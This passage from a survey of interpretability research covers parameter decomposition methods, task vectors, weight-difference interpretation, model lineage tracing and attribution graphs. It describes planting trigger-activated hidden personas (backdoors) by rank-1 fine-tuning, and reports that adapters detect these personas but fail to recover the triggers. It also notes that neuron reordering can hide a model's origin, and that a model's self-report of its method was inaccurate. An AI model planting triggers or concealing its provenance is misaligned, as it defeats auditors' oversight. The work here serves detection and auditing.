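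*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems with a method called SPD. To save memory, SPD splits each matrix separately into rank-one pieces uvᵀ, called subcomponents. As in SVD, v is the direction a subcomponent reads and u is the direction it writes. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to store.

SPD learns a causal importance g for every subcomponent on every input, instead of using a fixed number of active parts. A value of 0 means removing the subcomponent should make no difference, and a value of 1 means it has to stay. Small auxiliary networks predict these values.

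Random removal replaces the gradient estimates. At each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, it is 0.6. The method then runs the model with the masked weights and penalises any difference from the original output. Setting every g to 1 would avoid this penalty, so a second penalty pushes the values towards 0. A subcomponent keeps a high value only if the output suffers without it.

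Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. SPD recovered all the mechanisms, including those of two models that APD could hardly handle.

### Two athletes in GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. The original auxiliary networks processed one token at a time, so they could not account for the same word mattering more in one place than in another. Christensen and Smith gave them the surrounding tokens as input too.

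The first test used a toy model that had to find an earlier occurrence of a marker and repeat the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two steps. It needed one subcomponent for each of five of the model's six attention matrices and eleven for the sixth, which has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

The researchers then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Together, the sentences required 96 subcomponents, or about 1% of the model's size. In the first feed-forward layer, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these subcomponents in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the right sport and had little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous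 athlete, as one would expect if it stores the link from athlete to sport separately from the link from sport to athlete.

Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first feed-forward layer. But a direction that only helps the model recognise the name "Woods" would pass the same test, since the model can't look up the sport of someone it doesn't recognise. That explanation fits better with Google DeepMind's result, in which several early layers worked together to find an athlete's sport. Two sentences also constrain a decomposition very little. Christensen and Smith found that unused subcomponents could perform computations that the original model does not, and they had to add a loss computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time to discourage this.

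### What VPD changed

Braun and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition, their successor to SPD, in May 2026. They abbreviate it as VPD because APD was already taken.

The main change is that VPD searches for the most damaging masks. Random masks test many combinations but rarely include the worst one. Suppose a decomposition wrongly labels 100 pairs of parts as unneeded, each pair contributing +3 and −3 to the score of "Paris". Random masks would typically shift the score by about 12, because most of the errors cancel. Switching off every −3 and leaving every +3 on would shift it by 300. VPD looks for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the masks step by step to increase the damage. The search can weaken each subcomponent only as far as its causal importance allows.

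Another change in VPD, a penalty that grows slightly faster than use, discourages subcomponents that do two jobs. Suppose one piece reads "France", another reads "Seine", and both write "Paris". Their sum is still a rank-one matrix, so the rank-one form alone doesn't keep them separate. If each is used on 10% of tokens, and never both at once, a penalty proportional to use would be the same whether they were merged or separate. With an exponent of 1.1, chosen here for illustration, the penalty is 0.2^1.1 = 0.170 for the merged piece and 2 × 0.1^1.1 = 0.159 for the two separate pieces.

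VPD also keeps a leftover matrix for whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce, so that everything adds up exactly to the original weights. Its loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Importance | High causal importance values |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that the model needs often |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found |
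| Leftover | The size of the leftover matrix |

Braun and colleagues are not confident that these are the best choices. They lack a general measure of how simple a computation is, so they use the rank-one form and the frequency penalty as stand-ins.

### A small model in 10,000 pieces

The researchers tested VPD on a four-layer language model they had trained themselves, with a width of 768 and 67 million weights. They left out the embedding and unembedding matrices and decomposed the other 24, which hold about 28 million weights.

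VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text, or 2.1% of those in use. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all those in use take between 15 and 38 million. The full description is therefore about as long as the original weights, but the part needed for one token is, on average, roughly 1% to 3% of the size of the decomposed matrices.

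Braun and colleagues tested how well these few subcomponents reproduce the model by measuring its loss with different masks. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of training compute the original model had used when it first reached that loss. A model that recovers 27% predicts text as well as the original did about a quarter of the way through training.

| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
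|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The compute figures look worse than the losses because training improves a model very slowly near the end. A loss of 2.72 instead of 2.71 lowers the compute figure by almost 18 percentage points. With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance active, the model assigns the correct next token about a fifth less probability than the original does. That is a fairly good imitation, but it doesn't fully meet the third property in the list above. If the other subcomponents made no difference, the loss would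 stay at 2.71 whether they were off or at random strengths.

Few other researchers report this measure. Braun and colleagues found one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their own decomposition covers every layer and recovered 8% to 27%, which they consider favourable. The comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-4 is a far larger model.

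The search for damaging masks gave the worst result, showing that some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 3.8 after 80, then jumped to 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. At 40, the masked model typically gives about 10¹⁷ times less probability than the original does to the tokens the original expects.

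Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack. A long enough search can exploit interference between circuits that the model isn't using, so even a correct decomposition could fail. They suggest testing whether it survives the ablations that researchers want to make. That is sensible for planning an edit, but it leaves no clear standard for judging the central claim, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

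### Compared with transcoders

Braun and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four feed-forward layers with them at once. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This held whether they counted units per matrix, units per feed-forward layer, or the total number of active weights.

The comparison favoured VPD, which trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When the researchers gave both methods the same training objectives, VPD no longer beat transcoders on every measure, but it held up better when tested on an objective it had not trained on.

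The researchers also tested whether the subcomponents make sense to a reader. In an intruder test, a language model is given several passages on which a subcomponent matters and one on which it doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. They say those low values contribute almost nothing to the model's performance, and the losses of 2.94 and 2.95 in the table support this.

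VPD has a clearer advantage when given extra capacity. Given more units, a transcoder tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones. A feature for capital cities might become separate features for European and Asian capitals, and it is hard to say which version the model uses. When Braun and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, the number it used hardly changed, whereas the transcoders used more units when they had more. VPD's result is what the (0.6, 0.8) example would predict, since narrow pieces disturb one another when they stay on.

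### Attention across several heads

Transcoders replace feed-forward layers, and researchers have had trouble finding a similar substitute for attention. VPD treats attention matrices the same way as other weight matrices, so it also doesn't need to assume that each head is a separate unit.

Once VPD has split the query and key matrices, the attention score for a pair of tokens splits too. Leaving out the effect of distance between the tokens, it is

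Score = Σ (v_c · x)(u_c · u′_d)(v′_d · y)

where x is the vector at the current token, y is the vector at an earlier one, c runs over the query subcomponents and d over the key subcomponents. If x matches a query subcomponent at strength 2, y matches a key subcomponent at strength 3, and their written directions have a dot product of 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the score.

In the second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Researchers usually credit this behaviour to a single "previous token head", and the model has a head that fits that description, but the pair affects other heads too. The heads seem to copy somewhat different information from those tokens, though the evidence for that is weak.

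Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It affects the output mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is". Two key subcomponents respond to these earlier words, one to "it" and the other mostly to "there". The matching is crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an "it" from an unrelated sentence.

### Six subcomponents or 150

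Most predictions still involve hundreds of subcomponents, so the researchers looked for the smallest set that could still predict a single word. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They ran the search for "her" twice, once with the most damaging masks and once without them.

| | Without the damaging masks | With the damaging masks |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the set | 6 | 150 |
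| Probability of "her" with only this set on | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability under the most damaging masks | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. The six also work for "The lady lost". But they predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. They leave out everything that favours other words or holds those words back.

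The corresponding six for "The prince lost" respond less specifically to gender. When the researchers used them on the princess sentence, the model produced "his", which suggests that it predicts a male pronoun by default.

Braun and colleagues believe much of the research on circuits has the same problem, because it looks for small sets of parts that give the right answer without testing harmful combinations of the rest. In one example that supports their view, switching off one layer's attention output in the real model lowered the probability of a closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, but made no difference in the model reduced to its supposedly important subcomponents. Drori raises a similar objection to the small circuits in OpenAI's sparse models.

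But 150 is not the true number either. The larger set also falls short of the original 0.586 under damaging masks, and a longer search would presumably require an even larger set. In normal use, though, all the subcomponents are fully on, so the combinations that the search finds never occur. The six may well be the main route to the answer, but they are not the whole computation.

The explanation is incomplete even for the larger set. Braun and colleagues draw a graph of how strongly each subcomponent influenced the next on that one prompt, but it doesn't give the rule that connects them, so nobody could use it to calculate the model's output.

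### Changing an emoticon by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers picked one that is active on the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

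They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused less disturbance than the manual edit in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but more in other text. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the manual edit in both places.

The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, and a person can see exactly what it changed. But Braun and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents seemed to handle them and nothing else. None of their detailed examples concerns a fact like the capital of France, so it isn't known whether VPD would find a subcomponent for such a fact.

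### Is it ready for larger models?

When VPD was released, its developers wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about. They were more cautious in their paper, where they said they expected larger models to reveal new problems. Two other groups have since tried VPD on parts of larger models, with poor results.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) split one matrix in each of three models and compared VPD with the paper's own method, ASPD, and a transcoder adapted for the purpose. Guessing would score 20% on its intruder test. Another test removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change stayed confined to that feature. A score of 1 means no better than removing random subcomponents.

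| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder found, transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Intruder found, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of removal, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of removal, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Precision of removal, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as random ones. Ignoring low importance values, which had helped in Goodfire's own test, didn't change this. Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they may not have found the right settings for it. They also split one matrix at a time, while Goodfire split a whole model at once. Still, a method ready for large models should produce subcomponents that are easier to interpret than random ones, even on a single matrix.

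They blame VPD's training signal, which judges a subcomponent in layer 17 by its effect on the final output, many layers later. ASPD instead trains its pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, and ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations. Adding the same local signal to VPD helped only a little, raising its intruder scores on the larger models to 25% and 24%.

But ASPD gets its results partly because its requirements are looser. It doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights, or test whether the inactive pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's losses for both and left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. Without these losses, a method can more easily produce pieces that the model doesn't use. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder also counts as a parameter decomposition by this looser standard.

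They also used ASPD to split all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. With these pieces they re-examined a well-studied task, completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". They found pieces that respond to repeated names, in heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task. Removing one query piece and one key piece from a later head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Several other pieces remain only partly understood.

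*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* gives up a different requirement. Its method, SWD, approximates a matrix W by a product AB in which most entries of A and B are zero. Each unit in the middle is a rank-one piece that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. SWD chooses A and B to

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² with at most K nonzero entries

where h is an input that the matrix receives in practice. Like ROME's formula, this puts the errors where the model will seldom notice them. SWD doesn't learn which pieces each input needs. Researchers work that out afterwards for a particular task.

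As a result, SWD needs much less text. For one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, it came close to the original after a few thousand tokens, while the methods that train a replacement needed about a million. The original VPD levelled off at a higher loss, so the researchers compared circuits using a version trained on the matrix's own output instead. SWD's circuits had fewer connections than those from that version or from transcoders, in GPT-2 small and in a single matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Exact SVD also needed more connections than SWD, so the benefit comes from the zeros and not just from splitting the matrix.

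Replacing a whole model is harder because small errors add up from layer to layer. Replacing all of GPT-2 small's attention and feed-forward matrices gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, about the same as that of a sparse model of equal size trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. But the further training rewarded good predictions rather than agreement with the original matrices, so the result is partly a new model. According to the paper, the pieces are also not unique, since a different sample of text or number of zeros could produce others that work as well.

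Some mechanisms may be hard for VPD to separate at any size. Its training gains most from separating pieces that the model needs on different tokens. It can find a mechanism that is nearly always on, such as the pair behind attention to recent tokens, which matters on more than 96% of tokens. But splitting two mechanisms that were always on together would bring no benefit. A habit that a chatbot applies to every reply, such as politeness, might be hard to separate for this reason.

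Another obstacle is that decomposing a large model takes vast compute and is a risky investment, according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by Vigouroux and Sharkey, one of whom helped develop VPD. They propose splitting only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large catch-all part. In a four-block model, they used this method to extract a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Someone could use the same method to study how a model stores the capital of France, but it would not show what the catch-all part contains.

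## Comparing the weights of two models

Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other and study the change by itself, without explaining the billions of weights that pretraining had already set. The result is the weight difference:

δ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

where θ stands for all of a model's weights in a fixed order.

The difference often has a simple form as well. LoRA limits the rank of the change it makes to each weight matrix, and at the lowest setting that rank is 1.

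Subtracting one model's weights from another's only makes sense if both models started from the same weights. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) notes that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change a network's output. Suppose two models are identical except that one has a neuron for France followed by a neuron for Japan, and the other has them in the opposite order. The models behave the same way, but subtracting their weights gives "France minus Japan" in one row and "Japan minus France" in the next. Separately trained models differ in more than the order of their neurons. According to *MLDS* (2021), which describes a collection of thousands of small networks labelled with their training data, two networks trained the same way on the same data may have vastly different weights. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because each neuron starts in the place it had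 in the original model.

### Adding and subtracting behaviours

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the weight difference a task vector, τ, and used it to edit models:

θ(new) = θ + λτ

Adding λτ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model when λ = 1. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. For example, if fine-tuning raises one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, subtracting the task vector from the original (λ = −1) lowers that weight to 1.7. The researchers chose the size of λ by testing the edited model on held-out data.

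"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on abusive internet comments to make it more toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model to make it less toxic. The paper scored a thousand outputs from each version for toxicity and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check whether the edit had damaged the model's general language ability.

| Change to the original model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
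|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Training in reverse on toxic comments | 0.0% | Above 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. But the table only covers what the model writes. As with unlearning, subtraction might suppress a behaviour that the weights can still produce. Finding out would require a retraining test like Deeb and Roger's.

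Adding task vectors to a model combines skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an image model on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photos. A model with two task vectors added kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned copies. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2%. Most of the vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, and the largest overlaps were between similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

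*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers the explanation that the features inside a model with two task vectors are roughly the sum of the features inside two models that each have one of the vectors. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) notes that current ways of combining task vectors still fall short of the method's full potential.

Task vectors also support analogies. To judge whether Yelp reviews are positive without any labelled Yelp reviews, the researchers started with a vector from labelled Amazon reviews and corrected for the difference between the two sites' writing:

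τ(Yelp sentiment) = τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

In the T5-base model, the analogy raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 92.3% to 93.0%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4%, so the analogy closed more than half of the 1.1-point gap.

Nobody has to interpret a task vector to do this arithmetic. Ilharco and colleagues knew what the toxic vector did because they had chosen the comments that produced it. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may have the weight difference but not know what text produced it or how it changes the model's behaviour.

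### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) turns the comparison of two models' weights into a task with checkable answers. A method is given an original model, a fine-tuned version and a question about how they differ, and it has to answer in words. Interpretability methods are hard to grade because nobody knows the right explanation of most neural networks. In this task, researchers can choose the answer first and then make a pair of models that differ in that way.

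They made their first set of pairs like this:

1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, and a random three-digit code, such as 432.
2. Have another language model write replies full of references to the topic.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original with rank-1 LoRA so that it replies this way only if the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432".
4. Repeat for 4,760 topics, and set 100 of the copies aside for testing.

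When a message starts with the right code and asks whether language models are smart, the NBA copy compares them to star players. If the code is wrong or missing, it gives an ordinary answer.

Goel and colleagues then trained one more LoRA, which they call a DIT-adapter (for Diff Interpretation Tuning). They added the same adapter A to each of the other 4,660 copies in turn, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted only A to minimise

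Loss = −average of log P(correct topic | question), using the weights θ + δᵢ + A

Here θ is the original model and δᵢ is the weight difference of copy i. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, we can view θ + A as an interpreter whose input is a weight difference added to its weights, or view A as an attachment that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed.

A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On the 100 unseen topics, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked the same question without it. The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model 20 varied questions and had OpenAI's o4-mini guess the topic from its replies. These guesses scored 1.38, but they were about as good as the adapter's answers when the researchers put the right code in front of the questions. The adapter is therefore most useful to people who don't know the code, which usually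 includes inspectors looking for a planted behaviour.

The adapter also worked with a type of trigger that was not in its training data, an invisible character. It scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it could be anywhere. It also performed well on LoRA differences of higher rank. With full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, it still did well on Gemma3-4B but clearly worse on Qwen3-4B.

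The second set of pairs tested knowledge instead of a persona. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 different news stories that spread the headline's content over several paragraphs. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the stories alone, then trained a new adapter to state the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. It did better than asking the fine-tuned model for a news story and having o4-mini summarise it, partly because details from the stories ended up in the summary.

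### Where the descriptions fail

An adapter trained on one kind of change was useless on the other. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Same question without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues blame the small size and narrow range of their training data, and think more varied examples may help. Real fine-tuning often changes many behaviours at once, so an inspector would need an adapter that can handle changes it wasn't trained on. Every copy in the first experiment also had a hidden topic, so the adapter's training included no examples where the right answer was "none". A topic it reports in an unfamiliar model could therefore be a false alarm.

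The method also failed to find the triggers. The researchers trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and these got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. Guessing would get about one in a thousand right. Goel and colleagues suggest that to name a topic, the model only has to produce some version of the behaviour, while to name the code, it has to work backwards from whatever detects the code. They compare this to a program that answers "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can easily see that the program might answer "yes", but can't tell which input would produce that answer. They say this explanation is partly speculative.

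They also don't know whether the adapter responds to the changed weights themselves or to the activations those weights produce, so even a correct description doesn't show which weights produce the behaviour. Dynamic weight grafting, which moves parts of a weight difference from one copy of the model to another, is better suited to that question.

### Family trees from weights

Weight differences can also help show where a model came from. Developers fine-tune published models and others fine-tune the results, creating a family tree. Model-sharing sites let uploaders name a model's parent, but this is optional and nobody checks it.

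*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that reconstructs a lineage tree from the models' weights. MoTHer measures the distances between the models' weights. Suppose models P and Q are 1 apart, Q and R are 1 apart, and P and R are 1.4 apart. The shortest tree links P to Q and Q to R. The distances don't show whether P is the ancestor of both others, R is, or P and R are both children of Q. To choose the direction of each link, MoTHer uses the kurtosis of each model's weights, which measures how extreme the outlying values are.

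Two models with nearly identical weights almost certainly share an ancestor, since separate training runs produce very different weights. A large difference is weaker evidence that two models are unrelated, because someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder its neurons. This would change how far its weights are from the original's without changing its behaviour, and an inspector would have to undo the reordering before comparing the weights.

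Very closely related models are also hard to put in order. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested MoTHer on image models whose 12 descendants differed only in how long they had been trained, and the method failed.

### Family trees from outputs

If weights are like a genotype, a model's outputs are its phenotype, and some researchers infer ancestry from outputs alone. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows its method from population genetics. Each model plays the part of a population, each prompt is a gene, and each possible next token is a variant of that gene. The researchers ask every model for a single token many times per prompt, then compare how often each token comes up. The comparison uses Nei's genetic distance:

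D = −ln( Σ p·q / √(Σ p² · Σ q²) )

where p and q are the two models' frequencies for the same token after the same prompt. Suppose one model continues a prompt with "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20%, and another does so 60% and 40% of the time. Their distance is 0.06. A third model that answers "Paris" only 10% of the time and "Lyon" 90% is at a distance of 1.06 from the first.

Models that divide text into different tokens are harder to compare this way. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, note that for such models PhyloLM compares only the first four characters, so the start of a reply dominates the result. Their method collects whole replies to 600 prompts and uses a separate model to turn each reply into a vector representing its meaning. It then joins the vectors end to end and compresses them with a random matrix into one short vector. They call this vector the model's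 DNA, although it is computed entirely from the model's replies.

The evaluation used 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs, all drawn from 305 open models. A classifier trained on most of the pairs then judged the rest. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a related pair above an unrelated one, was as high as 0.992, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM. The method worked about as well when the prompts were lists of random words. But each test used only about 33 pairs, and two randomly chosen models are usually easy to tell apart. It would be harder to distinguish a model's direct descendant from another close relative.

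Some of the pairs counted as false positives for Wu and colleagues' method may be undocumented relatives. For example, the developers of Vicuna-7B v1.1 said they had fine-tuned it from Llama but did not say which version. Vicuna's vector falls among those of the original Llama models rather than the chat versions.

Distance between outputs is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning a model has had. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics problems moved its vector by 0.69, while using 10,000 problems moved it by 0.80.

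Neither method shows which of two models came first, because the distance from P to Q is the same as the distance from Q to P. Ogawa and colleagues get a direction from the probabilities that models assign to known text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text, and a model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. For each fine-tuning dataset, they calculate

Deviation from f to m = average over examples of (log-likelihood under m − log-likelihood under f)

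Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on medical text to make model A, then fine-tunes A on legal text to make model B. These invented log-likelihoods per token show the pattern:

| Model | Medical text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| A | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.3 |

Only the legal figure rises from A to B, as one would expect if A were B's parent. Both figures rise from the base model to B, so the base looks like a more distant ancestor. The legal figure falls from B to A, which suggests that A did not come from B. The method scores every possible parent-child pair this way and finds the tree with the highest total score.

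On 25 trees, most with seven models, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it used the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing. The main tests assume that the inspector knows the original model and all the fine-tuning datasets, and has access to every model in the tree. They also assume that nobody has merged two models the way Ilharco and colleagues did. Few real investigations would meet all these conditions.

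### What an inspector could learn

Comparing weights is most conclusive when a supplier says that a model is an unmodified copy of a published one. If the two models' weights are identical, the supplier is right. If they aren't, the comparison shows which matrices differ, although rounding the weights to save memory also changes them. A small difference isn't necessarily harmless, since a rank-1 change to each matrix was enough to give Goel and colleagues' models a hidden persona.

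An inspector who knows a model's parent can also check the model for the parent's known weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts developed against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. They also mention that one method for detecting backdoors (planted behaviours that a trigger sets off) performs worse without the base model's weights.

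All the weight-based comparisons need the weights of both models. Goel and colleagues' method, for example, uses the original model to train the adapter, then attaches the adapter to the fine-tuned model. A customer who can use a model only through an online service usually can't make such a comparison, but could still use the model's outputs to look for related models or to check whether an update has changed its behaviour.

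Neither kind of comparison explains how either model works. If both models learned in pretraining that Paris is the capital of France, and fine-tuning didn't change the weights that store this fact, those weights cancel in the subtraction. A backdoor already in the original model would cancel in the same way. Even when a change is described correctly, its effect depends on the weights around it. The NBA persona probably uses basketball facts stored in the original model, and the weight difference doesn't show where they are stored. Goel and colleagues raise the possibility of attaching a better-trained adapter to an original model and asking which of its behaviours would most concern its creators, but leave this as an open question.

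## How far explanations reach in models with billions of weights

Most methods for explaining weights have worked only on models far smaller than the ones companies sell. VPD split a model with 67 million weights, while Kimi K3 has about 42,000 times as many. In commercial models, researchers have mostly studied activations rather than weights. Their best tools can show how a model reached one answer, or which concepts are active at one point in a text, but not which weights hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

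### Tracing one answer

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, show the steps that lead a model to its next token on a single prompt. Researchers make one like this:

1. Train transcoders to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers, and run the prompt through them.
2. Hold the attention shares at their original values, so that the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication.
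3. Multiply each feature's activity by the strength of its connection to each later feature. A "Texas" feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to an "Austin" feature contributes 1.5.
4. Discard the weak connections, group similar features, and test the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, described an example in a podcast interview, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025). Given a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a next line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended in "green". Batson had expected the model to choose its rhyme only when it reached the last word.

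In the other example, addition, one path through the model supplied the last digit of the sum, as if from a memorised table, while others estimated its rough size. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People therefore can't rely on a model's own account of how it works.

These examples are some of the successes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The interviewer pointed out to Batson that the prompts were also short, around 100 tokens.

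Even a good graph doesn't explain why the model attended to some tokens and not others, because the method holds attention fixed. It also gives little information about where the model stores a fact. A graph can show that "Texas" led to "Austin", but the connection runs through the transcoder's weights, so the graph doesn't identify which of the model's own weights supplied the link.

### Reading concepts with the Jacobian lens

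The unembedding matrix reads early layers poorly because later ones still have to transform the vector. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in 2026, corrects for this. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate a matrix

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change in the first vector would alter the second. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives the usual effect of a direction on what the model says, now or later, instead of its effect in one text. To read a vector h, the researchers compute

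Lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm rescales the vector. The result is a ranked list of words.

Suppose the vector is (0, 1) and the unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0). Their dot product gives "Paris" a score of 0. If the later layers usually swap the vector's two numbers, J swaps them too, and the score becomes 1.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on other Claude models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens lists "spider" partway through the model, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

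Anthropic's researchers also replaced Claude's internal activation for "France" with the one for "China" in four prompts that asked for a capital, a language, a continent and a currency. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that the edit would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. This is good evidence that the four questions share an activation for the country, but it doesn't show that the facts about the country share weights, because separate sets of weights could all use the same activation as input. The result is compatible with Elhelo and colleagues' finding that different tasks depend on different neurons and heads.

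The directions that the lens finds account for little of a model's activity but have a large effect on what it can report. In one test, Claude was asked to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with another concept's lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped at equal strength.

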